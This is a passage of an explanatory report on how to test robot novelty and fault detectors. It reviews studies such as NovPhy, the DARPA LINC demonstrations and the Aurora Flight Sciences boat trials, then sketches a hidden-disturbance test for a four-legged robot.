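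*Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023) reports that another agent faced more than 60 hidden changes and missed 20% of the hard ones. A perfect score on 60 randomly drawn families of changes would give a useful limit, putting the miss rate below about 5%. However, these changes all came from one team and one game, Monopoly. An agent can also take several games of Monopoly to detect a change, while a robot on ice has a fraction of a second.

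*NovPhy* (2023) is closer to robotics. It tests eight kinds of novelty in simulated physical scenes and scores both the share detected and how long detection takes. It uses a classification from a SAIL-ON working group to spread the novelties over different types. Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, are mapping possible military surprises onto a similar classification. Such classifications help testers avoid repeating versions of the same problem, but they can be incomplete. Agia concedes that his two categories of robot failure, erratic behaviour and lack of task progress, "may not be exhaustive".

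### What a test for robots would need

Robot developers could start by testing a detector on disturbances created by people who did not design it. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) did this in simulation, using altered environments from three existing collections and running 300 episodes in each environment. The collections were public, however, so the disturbances were not hidden from the detector's designers. Developers can also use a program to search for a detector's weaknesses. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, used a generative model to produce plausible unfamiliar images and looked for those that a detector most confidently accepted as normal. The search exposed weaknesses that standard tests had missed, but it was limited to images the generative model could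 produce.

Faults from real deployments would be better still, because no designer selects them. Hardly any designer would have thought to test for the air-data fault on the Qantas flight, for example. Developers could freeze a detector and its threshold, then run it on the sensor logs of every incident reported afterwards. This shows whether and when the alarm would have fired, but not whether the fallback would have worked, because the logs don't record how the robot would have moved after the alarm.

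Recovery therefore needs trials on physical machines. DARPA's *Learning Introspective Control* describes a program for vehicles and robots that can respond to events their designers didn't predict, and DARPA's *Researchers Develop Missing LINC to Help Vehicles Adapt to Unknowns* (2024) reports a demonstration on Army robots. In the same program, the Boeing subsidiary Aurora Flight Sciences tested uncrewed boats under hazards such as component failures. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Aurora Flight Sciences Demonstrates AI Control on USVs* reports that the boats spent 63% of the time in the safe zone under manual control, 82% when AI assisted the operator and 94% when AI guided the boat. Recovery times fell by 34% with AI assistance and 61% with AI guidance. Time in the safe zone and recovery time both matter after a fault, but the results don't include a false alarm rate or show how a separate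 monitor would have performed.

In a full test of the example four-legged robot, outsiders could propose 30 families of disturbance and keep them secret until the developers had fixed the monitor, its threshold and the fallback. The testers would record AUROC, false alarms on normal runs and the time left at each alarm before the robot leaves the recoverable set. The robot would pass a family only if it avoided a fall in at least, say, 90% of the runs that would otherwise have ended in one. Even if the outsiders had drawn the families at random, which would be difficult, a robot that passed 27 of the 30 could still plausibly fail on as many as 24% of all families.
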